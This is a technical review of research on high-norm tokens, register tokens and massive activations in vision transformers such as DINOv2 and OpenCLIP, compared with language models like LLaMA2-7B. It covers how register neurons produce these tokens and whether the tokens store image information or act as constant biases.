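*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* tests the claims of Darcet and colleagues on released DINO, DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models, mostly with 5,000 labelled photographs from ImageNet. The main results, including those on what high-norm tokens contain, held for the giant DINOv2 model. Its artifact patches were about 2.5 times as likely as normal patches to be in areas with little information. Artifacts were also linked to redundant patches in OpenCLIP-B and a medium-sized DeiT-III model.

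The claim that high-norm tokens come with large models did not generalise. All the large models tested had them, but OpenCLIP-B had at least roughly as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H. Small DeiT-III models also had them, while DINO, DINOv2-S and DINOv2-B had none. This contradicts Darcet and colleagues less than it seems to, because their finding that only ViT-L and larger models are affected was about DINOv2, and they had also reported outliers in base-size OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models.

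The evidence is stronger for OpenCLIP-B than for DeiT-III-S, the smallest DeiT-III model. Token norms form two separate groups in OpenCLIP-B but only one in DeiT-III-S. Norms in DeiT-III-S are mostly between 200 and 900, with a tail that reaches 1,400, so there is no natural cutoff. The cutoff of 150 would label nearly every token in this model as high-norm.

The reassessment's top-2% cutoff avoids this problem, but the tokens it selected in DINOv2-S were less similar to their neighbours than ordinary tokens were, whereas those in the giant model were more similar. This makes sense if the DINOv2-S tokens are only the upper end of an ordinary distribution.

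The reassessment also covers two families of hierarchical vision transformers, Swin and PVT, which reduce the number of tokens in stages. Swin also restricts attention to small windows of the image. All but the smallest PVT model had two separate groups of norms, even one with only 25.4 million parameters. But in that model, high-norm patches were no more similar to their neighbours than normal patches were, and in Swin, the high-norm tokens clustered in patches that belonged together instead of appearing as isolated spots. These may be different phenomena that happen to produce long vectors. Measuring the largest single values would help determine whether they are.

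### Newer encoders

In *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers*, Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2025) studied five base-size encoders: CLIP, OpenCLIP, DINOv2, and the more recent SigLIP and SigLIP2, which also learn from images paired with text. They measured the largest entries inside the feed-forward block, just before the matrix that projects back down to the hidden state. Outliers typically began in blocks 5 to 8 of 12.

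In the most affected layers, the largest token norm averaged 35.8 in SigLIP and 148.2 in SigLIP2. The definition of a massive activation applies to the hidden state, so these norms can't establish whether either model meets it. But they are large at a point where the block could be about to add a massive activation to the hidden state. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) locates the few neurons that fire strongly before a high-norm patch appears at this same point in the block.

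Rounding weights and activations to 8 bits in the simplest way reduced SigLIP2's ImageNet accuracy from 78.47% to 26.04% and DINOv2-B's from 83.26% to 19.20%. DINOv2-B's drop is surprising because its output norms are clean. It doesn't establish that the model has massive activations, though, because channels with large values at many tokens also make rounding inaccurate.

Kim and colleagues also compared SigLIP's outlier tokens across images. At the layer most sensitive to rounding, these tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.26 for ordinary tokens. Outlier tokens are therefore similar whatever the image, as expected if they carry a nearly fixed value.

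High-norm patches still appear in larger encoders. *DINOv3* (2025) describes them in image backgrounds during the training of a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Language models and image encoders compared

The measurements by Sun and colleagues allow the most direct comparison, because they looked at single values in the hidden state in both kinds of model:

| | Language models | Image encoders |
|---|---|---|
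| Which models | All 25 tested, with no exception mentioned | CLIP ViT-L and DINOv2 ViT-L, but not MAE ViT-B, MAE ViT-L or DINOv2 ViT-S |
| Channels | Few and fixed, such as 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B | Few and fixed |
| Tokens | The first token, and in some models delimiters or words like "of" | Patches that change with the image |
| First layer | 2 of 32 in LLaMA2-7B | 13 of 24 in CLIP ViT-L |
| Last layer | 30 of 32 in LLaMA2-7B | 23 of 24 in DINOv2 ViT-L |
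| Constancy of value | Standard deviation of about 5.5% of the average in LLaMA2-7B | Close to the average over 1,000 images |

Language models and vision transformers differ most in which tokens hold massive activations and how early the activations appear. They appear after 6% of the layers in LLaMA2-7B and after 54% in CLIP ViT-L. The measurements of norms and feed-forward entries also show them starting between about 40% and 65% of the way through vision transformers.

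Kim and colleagues propose that the two differences have a common cause. A language model can identify a period as carrying little meaning from the start, while a vision transformer needs several layers to identify uninformative patches. To test this, they blacked out the background in a set of images, which should make empty patches easier to recognise. In SigLIP-B, outliers then appeared earlier and were larger. Blacking out the foreground made almost no difference. Models trained with registers, which start with no image content, also had outliers from early layers, as language models do.

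This is a good explanation of the late start, and the result with registers supports it independently of the altered images. The test with black backgrounds is weaker evidence on its own. Large areas of pure black are rare in photographs, so the model may have reacted to the unusual input rather than to how easy the empty patches were to find.

### Why some models have none

Model size clearly matters within DINOv2, but it can't fully explain which models have massive activations. The smallest GPT-2 model has them, with the same 12 layers, 768 channels and 12 attention heads as ViT-B. OpenCLIP-B, also that size, has high-norm tokens, while MAE ViT-L is larger and has no massive activations.

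Even within DINOv2, ViT-S and ViT-G differ in training as well as size. Oquab and colleagues distilled the smaller released models from the giant ViT-G, training them to match its outputs. A small model trained without a giant teacher might behave differently.

The evidence on training length is cleaner, because Darcet and colleagues followed a single model and saw high-norm tokens emerge after a third of its training. Language models develop them sooner. Wang and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia language models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found high-norm tokens already present after 5,000 of 143,000 training steps, or 3.5%. Longer training might also produce them in DINOv2 ViT-S, but testing this would require training the small model for much longer.

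MAE's training objective may explain why it lacks massive activations, although DINOv2 also has to predict masked patches and its large models still have them. MAE's encoder has to keep enough detail for the decoder to reconstruct missing pixels, so overwriting a patch with a constant would make reconstruction harder. The encoder also sees only a quarter of the patches in training, which leaves fewer redundant ones to overwrite.

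The three ViT-L models also differ in training data and patch size, as well as objective. He and colleagues trained MAE on about 1.2 million images, while CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs and DINOv2 on 142 million images. MAE's patches are 16 pixels wide, compared with 14 for the other two. Any of these differences might affect whether a model has massive activations.

DINO and DINOv2 are even harder to compare. Darcet and colleagues contrasted a base-size DINO with the giant DINOv2, which differ in size, data, objective and patch width. At base size, neither family has high-norm tokens. DINO may therefore look like an exception mainly because nobody released a large version of it.

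Comparing only base-size models removes this problem. OpenCLIP-B and DeiT-III-B have high-norm tokens, while DINO and DINOv2 models of that size don't, which suggests that learning from text or labels makes these tokens more likely. But the models' training data also differ. Darcet and colleagues trained DeiT-III and DINOv2 on the same images and found high-norm tokens in both, but they used a base-size DeiT-III and a large DINOv2, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective either.

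Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, attribute artifacts to a combination of global attention and coarse supervision. If training evaluates only a model's summary of the whole image, the model can use background patches as a shortcut for representing that summary. This explanation fits CLIP, DeiT-III and MAE. It fits DINO less well, because DINO's training also works on summaries of whole images, yet DINO has no high-norm tokens. But Shi, Yu and Yang identify artifacts by how similar each patch is to the [CLS] token, so their explanation may cover more than high norms.

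Another possible cause is the causal mask in language models. Wang and colleagues suspect that it matters because they found no high-norm tokens in BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, three language models without a causal mask. But CLIP and DINOv2 develop massive activations without one. The comparison with BERT is also confounded, because all three language models rescale the hidden state after every block, as the original transformer did, which prevents large values from building up.

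Wang and colleagues also cite as evidence that Mistral-7B, which limits how far back each token can attend, has no high norms at the first tokens. But Sun and colleagues found massive activations at its first token. The results may differ because some language models add a marker in front of the text. In Mixtral-8x7B, a related model, adding this marker moved some of the massive activations onto it. Wang and colleagues count the first token of the user's text as the initial one, so they could have missed the effect if their Mistral input included a marker.

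A vision transformer's starting weights can affect how many high-norm tokens it has, so two encoders could differ even if their size, data and objective were identical. *Procedural Core* (2026) compares a model that starts from default weights with one that starts from specially structured weights. After both had trained on natural images, 2.20% of tokens were above the high-norm cutoff in the default model and 1.39% in the other. The peak share of attention going to high-norm tokens was 50.4% in the default model and 17.7% in the other. The reduction remained when the structured query and key weights were shuffled, and it seems to come mostly from the value and output weights.

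## How does a vision transformer produce them?

In the two image encoders that researchers have traced most closely, high-norm patches appear after a single feed-forward block, and at most a few dozen neurons determine which patches these are. It is less clear why those neurons fire on some patches and not others. In a separate line of work, researchers predict the direction of the high-norm vectors from the network's weights. They later applied this method to language models, which allows a fairly detailed comparison.

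### Register neurons

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid, Efros and Gandelsman mainly studied OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, a base-size model with 16-pixel patches. They ran 1,000 ImageNet images through it and recorded the largest patch norm after every attention and feed-forward block. This norm jumps after the feed-forward block of layer 6, and the highest attention score rises soon afterwards, as in LLaMA2-7B.

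They then looked at neurons in the feed-forward blocks. A neuron here is one entry of the wide intermediate vector, after the nonlinear function. Its activation scales a fixed vector of output weights, which the block adds to the token's hidden state. At the patches with the highest norms, fewer than ten neurons were far more active than the rest. Some neurons in earlier layers were already firing at the same patches before any norm had risen.

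Jiang and colleagues call these register neurons, and find them as follows:

1. Run a set of images through the model and mark every patch whose norm exceeds 75 once the high norms have appeared.
2. Take every neuron up to a chosen layer and average its activation over the marked patches.
3. Keep the ten neurons with the highest averages.

A base-size model has 12 × 3,072, or 36,864, of these neurons, so ten are about 0.03% of them.

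This procedure only finds a correlation, since a neuron might fire at high-norm patches without causing the high norm. To test for causation, Jiang and colleagues picked a patch at random, copied each register neuron's highest activation in the image to that patch, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch then had the high norm and drew the [CLS] token's attention in the last layer, while the other patches became ordinary. An extra token that isn't part of the image and starts as all zeros can also take on the high norm, so researchers can add a register to a model without retraining it.

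Two controls show that the choice of neurons matters. Moving the activations of an equal number of random neurons in each layer had no such effect, and neither did giving the random neurons the register neurons' high activations. Large activations alone are therefore not enough to produce the effect, and the difference must lie in the neurons' output weights. In four register neurons from layer 5, these weights were unusually large in the same few channels, such as 408 and 579.

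This suggests how a GELU feed-forward block can write a massive activation without the quadratic amplifier of the Llama family. GELU hardly changes a large positive input, so if a few register neurons dominate at a patch, the output in channel k is roughly

F_k(x) ≈ Σ_i w_ki (g_i · x)

Here the sum runs over the active register neurons, g_i holds neuron i's input weights, and w_ki is its output weight for channel k. The formula leaves out constant terms. If the weights w_ki are large and have the same sign, the contributions add up. A patch that matches the input weights twice as well gets about twice the value, whereas the quadratic formula would give it four times as much. For most patches, g_i · x is negative or small, so GELU keeps the output near zero.

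Researchers can control the location of the high norms precisely enough to hide part of an image. An attacker can sometimes make CLIP misclassify an object by writing the name of a different object on it. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms onto the patches with the text, the success rate of these attacks fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Covering the text with the average pixel value instead reduced it to 7.6%.

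The experiment also worked in DINOv2 ViT-L/14. In this model, the high norms appear after the feed-forward block of layer 17 (the eighteenth of 24, since numbering starts at zero). Fewer than 25 neurons in that layer stand out at the patch with the highest norm. Jiang and colleagues raised the norm threshold to 150 and kept 45 neurons from layers up to 17. When they moved these neurons' activations to any patch they chose, the high norms and the attention moved there too, as before.

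These tests show what happens once the register neurons fire, but not why they fire where they do. In OpenCLIP, changing the neurons in layer 5 or earlier also changes the activations in layer 6, so part of the cause is in those earlier layers. Jiang and colleagues didn't examine how attention blocks or position vectors contribute. Position vectors probably matter in at least some models, since Darcet and colleagues traced vertical stripes of high-norm tokens in DINOv2 to the resizing of its position grid.

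The published version adds a simple mathematical model of register neurons. According to an independent summary of the paper, its first proposition concerns a neuron that reads one direction of the hidden state and writes to another, where the final task layer ignores both. Such a neuron can create an attention sink without changing the prediction. The basic reason is easy to see. If W is the task layer and u is the direction that the neuron writes to, then Wu = 0, and so

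W(x + αu) = Wx

for any α, however large. The model therefore explains how a network could afford such neurons. Being harmless isn't a reason for training to produce them, though, so the proposition leaves open why they appear in large DINOv2 models and not in small ones.

### Predicting the direction from the weights

In *SINDER*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) examined the output of the giant DINOv2 model on 500 ImageNet images. High-norm patches had an average norm of 434.0, compared with 57.6 for the others. Within an image, the average angle between two high-norm patches was only 3.1 degrees, while the average over all pairs of patches was 72.8 degrees. When they averaged the high-norm patches of each image and compared these averages between images, the angle was only 5.5 degrees.

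If the direction hardly depends on the image, it should be possible to compute it from the weights. This idea comes from the power method in linear algebra, where repeatedly multiplying almost any vector by the same matrix turns it towards one particular direction. The vector also gets longer if the matrix stretches that direction. A transformer's layers aren't identical, but a similar build-up can occur. A component that grows by 20% in each of 20 layers ends up 38 times as large.

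To apply this, Wang and colleagues replaced each layer with a matrix. They pretended that the model receives a single token. Softmax over one token always gives a weight of 1, so queries and keys drop out and attention reduces to the value and output matrices. They also ignored the division in LayerNorm. For the nonlinear part of the feed-forward block, they fed in 100,000 random inputs and fitted the matrix that best reproduced the outputs. If A and C are the resulting matrices for the attention and feed-forward blocks, then, apart from constant terms, the layer multiplies the hidden state by

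E = (I + C)(I + A)

and all the layers up to layer i multiply it by

G_i = E_i E_(i−1) … E_0

Every matrix has an input direction that it stretches the most, called its leading right singular vector. The stretched output points along the matrix's leading left singular vector. Wang and colleagues predicted that high-norm patches at layer i would point along the leading left singular vector of G_i, and named the patches "singular defects".

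The prediction was very close after layer 20 and somewhat worse between layers 15 and 19, where the high norms first appear. Even a single layer's attention block, without the feed-forward block or the earlier layers, gave angles below 40 degrees after layer 19. This is far better than chance, since a random direction in 1,536 channels is nearly always more than 85 degrees from any given vector. The account also fits the observation that the high-norm direction in DINOv2 varies from layer to layer, because G_i changes with depth.

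Two interventions support the idea that the stretching causes the high norms. Wang and colleagues capped how much any linear layer could stretch a vector, and lower caps led to fewer high-norm patches with smaller norms. This test is imprecise because it changes the whole network, and low caps also seemed to damage the ordinary features. They then fine-tuned the model on 30,000 images to make defective patches resemble their neighbours, adjusting only the singular values, which are the amounts of stretching. The high norms disappeared, and the singular values generally shrank. The largest changes were in layers 5 to 25, though this range partly reflects the method, which adjusted only the first affected layer and the ten before it.

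However, this theory doesn't explain which patches get high norms. The same matrices apply to every patch, so they predict only the direction a vector will point if it grows. A patch can be redundant only in comparison with other patches, and the single-token assumption rules out such comparisons.

The theory may still describe what the register neurons do. Several neurons that write to the same channels would give the block a strong preferred output direction, which could be its leading left singular vector. One could check this in DINOv2 ViT-L by measuring the angle between that vector and the register neurons' output weights.

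### What had to change for language models

Wang and colleagues applied the theory to language models in 2025. The single-token assumption is more accurate there, because the causal mask makes it exact for the first token. Other parts of the theory needed revision, because high norms in these models appear and disappear abruptly.

For LLaMA2-7B, Wang and colleagues analysed each layer separately instead of combining the layers into G_i. Layers 3 to 30 barely alter the high-norm tokens, so including them in a combined analysis could make them look responsible for high norms that they only pass on. The leading left singular vector was 6.05 degrees from the observed high-norm direction at layer 2, which creates the high norms, and 2.93 degrees at layer 31, which removes them. The angles were large in the layers between.

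Singular vectors can't distinguish a layer that creates a high norm from one that removes it, because they show how strongly a layer can act along a direction but not whether its output adds to the input or cancels it. To analyze the removal, Wang and colleagues used eigenvectors, which are vectors that a matrix only multiplies by a number. If a layer changes x to x + Rx and the result is close to zero, then Rx ≈ −x, so a high-norm vector should be an eigenvector of R with a negative eigenvalue. They found a close match at layer 31 and similar patterns in other language models.

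Wang and colleagues also identified what triggers the jump. At the feed-forward block of layer 2, the average norm of a first token rises from 3.49 to 932.25. They approximated this block with a matrix and fed each of the matrix's right singular vectors, scaled to length one, into the real block. Only the leading vector produced a very large output. First tokens had a component of about 1.5 along this direction, roughly 43% of their length. The component was much smaller when the same words were in second position.

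Removing this component just before the block eliminated the high norms, but the model then produced random text. This experiment changes the block's input, whereas its counterpart in image encoders, moving the register neurons' activations, changes the neurons' output. Researchers know which direction triggers the jump in language models, but they haven't yet shown an equivalent for image encoders. The input weights of the register neurons would be an obvious place to look.

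### The two mechanisms side by side

| | LLaMA2-7B | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | DINOv2 giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the norm rises | In one feed-forward block | In one feed-forward block | In one feed-forward block | Gradually |
| Where | Layer 2 of 32 | About halfway through | About three-quarters of the way through | From about layer 15 of 40 |
| Feed-forward design | SwiGLU | GELU | GELU | SwiGLU |
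| What researchers changed | The input direction that triggers the jump | Ten register neurons | 45 register neurons | The singular values of the weights |
| End of the network | Layer 31 removes the high norm | Still high at the output | Falls in the last layer | Still high at the output |

Wang and colleagues report that the norm rises abruptly in language models and gradually in vision transformers. The two smaller image encoders don't fit this division, because the norm rises after a single feed-forward block in both. DINOv2 ViT-L also loses much of its high norm in the last layer, as language models tend to do. The gradual pattern comes from the giant DINOv2 model and may not be typical of vision transformers.

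The feed-forward design doesn't explain the difference either. The giant DINOv2 model uses SwiGLU, as the Llama family does, and its norms build up slowly, while OpenCLIP uses GELU and its norms jump. Nobody seems to have checked whether the giant DINOv2 model contains a quadratic amplifier like the one in LLaMA2-7B.

The closest resemblance is between LLaMA2-7B and the two smaller encoders. In each, a feed-forward block writes large values into a few fixed channels, and attention then concentrates on the affected tokens. The values inside that block are also extreme in both kinds of model. Wang and colleagues showed how much these extreme values matter in LLaMA3-8B. Rounding its weights and activations to 8 bits raised perplexity from 6.22 to 63.31. Perplexity was 10.86 when they kept higher precision only for the feed-forward output matrices in the layers that create or remove the high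 norms.

It is less certain that vision and language models use a similar number of neurons to produce massive activations. Jiang and colleagues counted individual neurons, while the work on LLaMA2-7B identified a direction. Many neurons with small weights could together respond to a single direction, so settling this would require running the register-neuron procedure on a language model.

### Does the causal mask explain the choice of token?

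A causal mask makes the first token easy to single out, because the early layers apply the same function to it in every text. In LLaMA2-7B, this function raises the norm even of random vectors. When Wang and colleagues put such vectors in first position, the vectors' norms after layer 2 were higher than 46.88, the average for ordinary tokens later in the text, though often lower than the norms of real words in that position.

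No patch in an image encoder has this advantage, so the network has to select patches by their content, and perhaps partly by their position vectors. Register neurons may be what turns background patches into the shortcuts that Shi, Yu and Yang describe.

But language models also select some tokens by content. Wang and colleagues removed every attention block from LLaMA2-7B and fed in each token of the vocabulary on its own. Four of the five tokens with the largest norms after layer 2 were the period, the Chinese full stop, the newline and the start-of-text marker. Because these tokens developed high norms without attention, Wang and colleagues conclude that attention plays an insignificant part in this second route.

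That conclusion is probably too strong. Only the first period in a text gets a high norm in LLaMA2-7B. The model adds information about position only inside its attention blocks, so without attention every period in a text would have the same hidden state and therefore the same norm. Attention must therefore prevent the high norm at later periods, even if the first period gets its high norm without attention. When language models select tokens by content, the selection seems to depend on the surrounding tokens too, as it does in image encoders.

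In an image encoder, the [CLS] token starts out the same for every image, but it would be a poor place to store a constant because it has to gather a summary of the image. Register tokens also start out the same but don't have to summarize the image, which may be why the high norms move from patches to registers in DINOv2. Darcet and colleagues noticed that the registers' norms seemed to fall at a few distinct levels, whereas the patches' high norms had been more spread out.

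So a network without a causal mask can learn to use the same token every time, as long as a suitable one is available. The mask explains why that token is so often the first one in a language model, but not why a network needs high-norm tokens at all. A more direct test of the mask's role would train two otherwise identical image encoders, one with a causal mask over the patches and one without, and check whether the high norms move to the first patch in the masked one.

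## Are they constant biases or stores of information about the image?

High-norm tokens contain information about the whole image, but image encoders seem to work about as well when researchers replace that information with a constant. Darcet and colleagues interpret these tokens as redundant patches that large models learn to recognise and use to "store, process and retrieve global information", such as which object the image shows. Sun and colleagues propose, as an alternative, that massive activations are constants that act as biases, as in language models, and that register tokens have a similar function.

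Replacing these tokens with their average across images should make the model do worse if it retrieves information about the image from them, but should do no harm if it only needs a constant. However, the main evidence for storage comes from reading the tokens, and the main evidence for biases comes from overwriting them, so the results conflict less than the interpretations do.

### What probes find

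A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the hidden states of a frozen model. If it can predict the class of an image from a single token, that token must contain information about the class.

Darcet and colleagues ran this test on the output of the giant DINOv2 model. For each image they picked one token at random, either from the high-norm patches or from the others, and trained the probe on that token alone. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* and *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* report similar tests on other models. These are the accuracies on ImageNet:

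| Model | Source | [CLS] | High-norm token | Ordinary patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 giant | Darcet and colleagues | 86.0% | 69.0% | 65.8% |
| DINOv2 giant | *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* | 81.6% | 68.3% | 50.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* | 85.6% | 84.5% | 73.3% |
| OpenCLIP-B | *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* | 75.8% | 69.5% | 59.2% |
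| DeiT-III-M | *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* | 81.1% | 79.0% | 69.2% |
| DINOv2-S | *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* | 74.8% | 57.0% | 55.6% |
| Swin-S | *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* | 82.0% | 76.2% | 74.1% |
| PVT-b2 | *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* | 80.9% | 63.5% | 69.3% |

The ordinary patch in the DINOv2 ViT-L row comes from the centre of the image. Swin and PVT have no [CLS] token, so their [CLS] column uses the average of all patches.

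High-norm tokens predict the class better than ordinary patches in every standard vision transformer in the table. The difference is about 10 points in OpenCLIP-B and DeiT-III-M but only 1.4 points in DINOv2-S, which makes sense because the top 2% of tokens in that model are not a separate group. PVT-b2 shows the opposite pattern, so the result doesn't extend to all hierarchical models.

The size of the advantage in the giant DINOv2 model is less certain, because one study found 3 points and the other found 18. The reassessment trained its probes on 200,000 images that each contained at least one high-norm token, but it isn't clear whether this explains the difference.

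The advantage was much larger on tasks that require fine distinctions. When Darcet and colleagues trained probes to identify aircraft models, accuracy was 79.1% from a high-norm token and 17.1% from an ordinary one. For car models it was 85.2% and 10.8%. A random patch in a photograph of an aircraft may show only sky, which doesn't help to identify the aircraft. High-norm tokens are also mostly in uniform backgrounds, so the information about the aircraft must have reached them from other patches through attention. This is some of the best evidence that high-norm tokens store information about the image.

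High-norm patches also lose information about their own part of the image. In the giant model, a probe found the exact position of an ordinary patch 41.7% of the time, compared with 22.8% for a high-norm patch. Its average error was 0.79 for ordinary patches and 5.09 for high-norm ones. Probes for reconstructing a patch's pixels also did worse on high-norm patches.

The reassessment confirmed the loss of pixel information in all four standard vision transformers it probed. The reconstruction error for high-norm tokens was 2.7 times that for ordinary tokens in the giant DINOv2 model, 1.9 times in DeiT-III-M and 1.7 times in OpenCLIP-B. It was still 1.4 times as large in DINOv2-S, which has no separate group of high-norm tokens, so some of this loss occurs without such a group.

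The results for position are more mixed than the reassessment suggests. In OpenCLIP-B, the probe found the exact position of 8.2% of high-norm tokens and 6.8% of ordinary ones, although its average error was larger for high-norm tokens. Accuracy is also hard to interpret, because a probe can do well by guessing the places where high-norm tokens usually occur. In PVT-b2, the probe was right 100% of the time, but it could do this without reading anything from the token if the same patch in the final grid always had the highest norm.

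Either a constant or a summary of the image could replace a patch's local information, so losing that information is compatible with both accounts. The classification probes are more relevant to the dispute, but they don't show that the model uses the information they decode.

Jiang and colleagues added a token of zeros to DINOv2 ViT-L and moved the register neurons' activations to it. A probe on this token reached 84.5% accuracy, the same as a probe on a high-norm patch. Accuracy was almost the same when the token started as random values or as the average patch. A probe on a register from a version of the model trained with four registers reached 83.1%.

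The model was trained without this extra token, yet the token held enough information to classify most images. It may have replaced the high-norm patches as a store of information about the image. But attention adds information to every token, so a token without content of its own might end up with a summary of the image whether or not the model later uses it. Probing a similar extra token without the register neurons' activations would help distinguish these explanations.

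Later papers often start from the view that registers store information about the image. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) describes registers as holding global information that would otherwise end up in patches. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) interprets the results of Jiang and colleagues as a sign that registers encode systematic information, and investigates what that information is.

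Registers may contain a good summary of the image, but for classification, at least, they seem to add little to the information in the other tokens. The reassessment trained a classifier on the [CLS] token and the average patch. Adding the four registers changed its accuracy from 82.28% to 82.12% in the small DINOv2 model, from 85.07% to 84.92% in the base model and from 86.62% to 86.74% in the large one.

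### What happens when researchers replace them with constants

Sun and colleagues repeated their language-model intervention on CLIP ViT-L. They overwrote the two largest activations at layer 13, where massive activations first appear, and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. In this test, CLIP chooses the class whose name has the text vector closest to the image's vector, without any training on the labels.

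| Massive activations in CLIP ViT-L | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.5% |
| Set to zero | 59.8% |
| Set to their average | 75.5% |

As in LLaMA2-7B, the model needs the values, but they don't need to vary with the input. Zeroing them does much less damage in CLIP, though. LLaMA2-7B fell to roughly the level of guessing, while CLIP still chose the right class out of 1,000 about 60% of the time. One possible reason is that massive activations appear halfway through CLIP, so fewer layers depend on them.

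The experiment changes only two values and leaves the affected tokens' other channels unchanged. It is therefore strong evidence that the massive activations are constants in CLIP, but not that the tokens containing them are constant. The other channels of a high-norm patch could still store information about the image.

Jiang and colleagues replaced more of what high-norm tokens contribute. When they set the register neurons in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to zero, zero-shot accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. This is a drop of 15.7 percentage points, or 22% of the original accuracy. (The paper's main text describes it as a drop of about 20%, which is correct only in relative terms.)

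They then gave each attention head an additional key k′ and value v′. To set these, they averaged the keys and values of an added register token over 1,000 images. With the extra pair, the output of a head at token t becomes

output_t = Σ_i p_ti v_i + p′_t v′

where p_ti is the attention that token t pays to token i, and p′_t is the attention it pays to the extra key. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, and no high-norm tokens appeared in any layer.

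Since k′ and v′ are the same for every image, they can't store information about a particular one. OpenCLIP therefore doesn't need massive activations, or any image-specific content that comes with them, to classify images as well as before. But the patches that would have had high norms are still in the sequence, and they could still pass on global information through their ordinary channels, perhaps with less attention from other tokens.

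The word "bias" is also slightly misleading. The vector v′ is constant, but p′_t depends on the query, so the head can add a lot of v′ to one token and almost none to another. This means v′ can still help the model respond differently to different images.

The evidence about registers is more complete because researchers have replaced entire register vectors. Sun and colleagues took DINOv2 models trained with four registers and, after every layer, replaced all four with their averages over 10,000 ImageNet images. This should remove any information the registers have collected about the current image.

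| DINOv2 with registers | Original accuracy | Registers set to their averages |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| ViT-B | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| ViT-L | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| ViT-G | 87.0% | 87.0% |

In the last layer of the giant model, most of the [CLS] token's attention goes to the one register with massive activations. Replacing the other three registers as well did no harm, which suggests that they weren't storing information about the image.

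Sun and colleagues found the same in MAE. Some MAE classifiers average the patches and ignore an extra token left over from training, so this token works as a register. When they fixed it at its average value, accuracy stayed at 82.6% for the base model, 85.5% for the large and 86.7% for the huge. But MAE ViT-B and ViT-L don't have massive activations, so this result is about registers in general.

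Classification may be a poor test of storage, because [CLS] already contains a summary of the image. Dense tasks, which require an answer for each part of an image, could depend more on what patches retrieve from registers. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) tests two dense tasks, segmentation and correspondence (matching parts of one image to parts of another), as well as classification.

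The study compared zeroing the registers with three ways of replacing them, one of which used their average. All three replacements kept performance within about 1 point of the original on all three tasks. In a small DINOv3 model with replaced registers, classification accuracy was 62.0%, correspondence was between 78.6% and 78.8%, and segmentation was 78.6%. Zeroing the registers caused large drops. Zeroing four random patches instead reduced performance by at most 1 point in the small models, so these models are much more sensitive to losing registers than to losing ordinary patches.

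Replacing [CLS] with its average reduced classification accuracy to 0.1%, the same as zeroing it. This control shows that replacing a token with its average does hurt performance when the model needs the token's image-specific content. Replacing the registers with their averages hurt performance very little.

These results make it seem unlikely that registers store information about the image, at least for the tasks and models in the study. The main uncertainty is model size, because DINOv2 ViT-S without registers has no massive activations. A larger model might use its registers differently, and the result for the giant DINOv2 model covers only classification.

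Registers in larger models seem to do more than hold a few large values. Jiang and colleagues combined the four registers of DINOv2 ViT-L into one artificial token by keeping the value with the largest magnitude in each channel. They compared what this token and the original four registers added to the other tokens in the last attention block. The average cosine similarity was 0.834, so roughly 30% of the squared length of the original contribution pointed in other directions. This remainder could contain information about the image, but it could also come from four registers that each provide a different constant.

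### What sparse autoencoders add

*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* seems at first to support the view that registers store information about the image but high-norm patches do not. Varma, Rufail, Khullar and Sharma trained sparse autoencoders on layer 8 of the small DINOv2 model, with and without registers. A sparse autoencoder approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that these features are easier to interpret than individual channels.

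To label a feature, they collected the nine patches that activated it most and had a vision-language model describe them. Features from registers were mostly associated with high-level concepts, and features from high-norm patches with background and texture. They therefore propose that high-norm patches are "texture sinks", which carry structural information and keep it from interfering with the rest of the image.

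The labels are weak evidence for this. If high-norm patches are usually in uniform backgrounds, a description of those patches will mention background and texture whatever their vectors contain. Darcet and colleagues found that the vectors lose information about their patches' pixels. The tokens may also be of a different kind, since the small DINOv2 model probably has no separate high-norm group.

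The study also measures what happens when features are missing. For each image, Varma and colleagues set the five most active features to zero, decoded the remaining ones and put the result back into the model. They then measured how much the cosine similarity of the representations dropped:

| Tokens with altered features | Five most active features | Five least active features |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | 48.17% | 47.05% |
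| High-norm patches | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| All tokens, model without registers | 0.65% | 0.30% |
| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86% | 7.39% |

They conclude from this that register features are about 150 times as important for keeping representations stable. But zeroing a feature removes any constant it carries along with any information about the image. The bias account predicts a large drop too, so this comparison can't distinguish between the two accounts.

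Removing the least active register features also appears to do almost as much damage as removing the most active ones, which is suspicious. According to a figure in the paper, the autoencoders use exactly six features at a time. If the five least active features come from those six, at least four of them are also among the five most active. If they come from the inactive features, setting them to zero changes nothing, and the damage must come from the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. For autoencoders trained only on registers or only on high-norm patches, the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the original was about 0.63. Replacing registers with their reconstructions, without removing any features, would show how much of the damage comes from reconstruction error.

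Varma and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the removed features doesn't explain most of the drop. After a large enough disruption, the same few features became most active regardless of the image, which they interpret as a sign that registers stabilise the model. This interpretation is closer to the bias account than the contrast between semantic registers and textured patches suggests.

They also replaced registers with averages, and this result is harder to reconcile with the others. Replacing one register reduced cosine similarity by about 0.01, but replacing a second increased the drop to about 0.50. Yet Sun and colleagues replaced all four registers in a DINOv2 model of the same size and lost only 0.2 points of accuracy. A representation can change without affecting classification, but a change this large would normally affect a frozen classifier. The two studies may have computed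 their averages differently. The accuracy result seems more reliable, because the study that tested segmentation and correspondence also found that replacement does little harm in small models.

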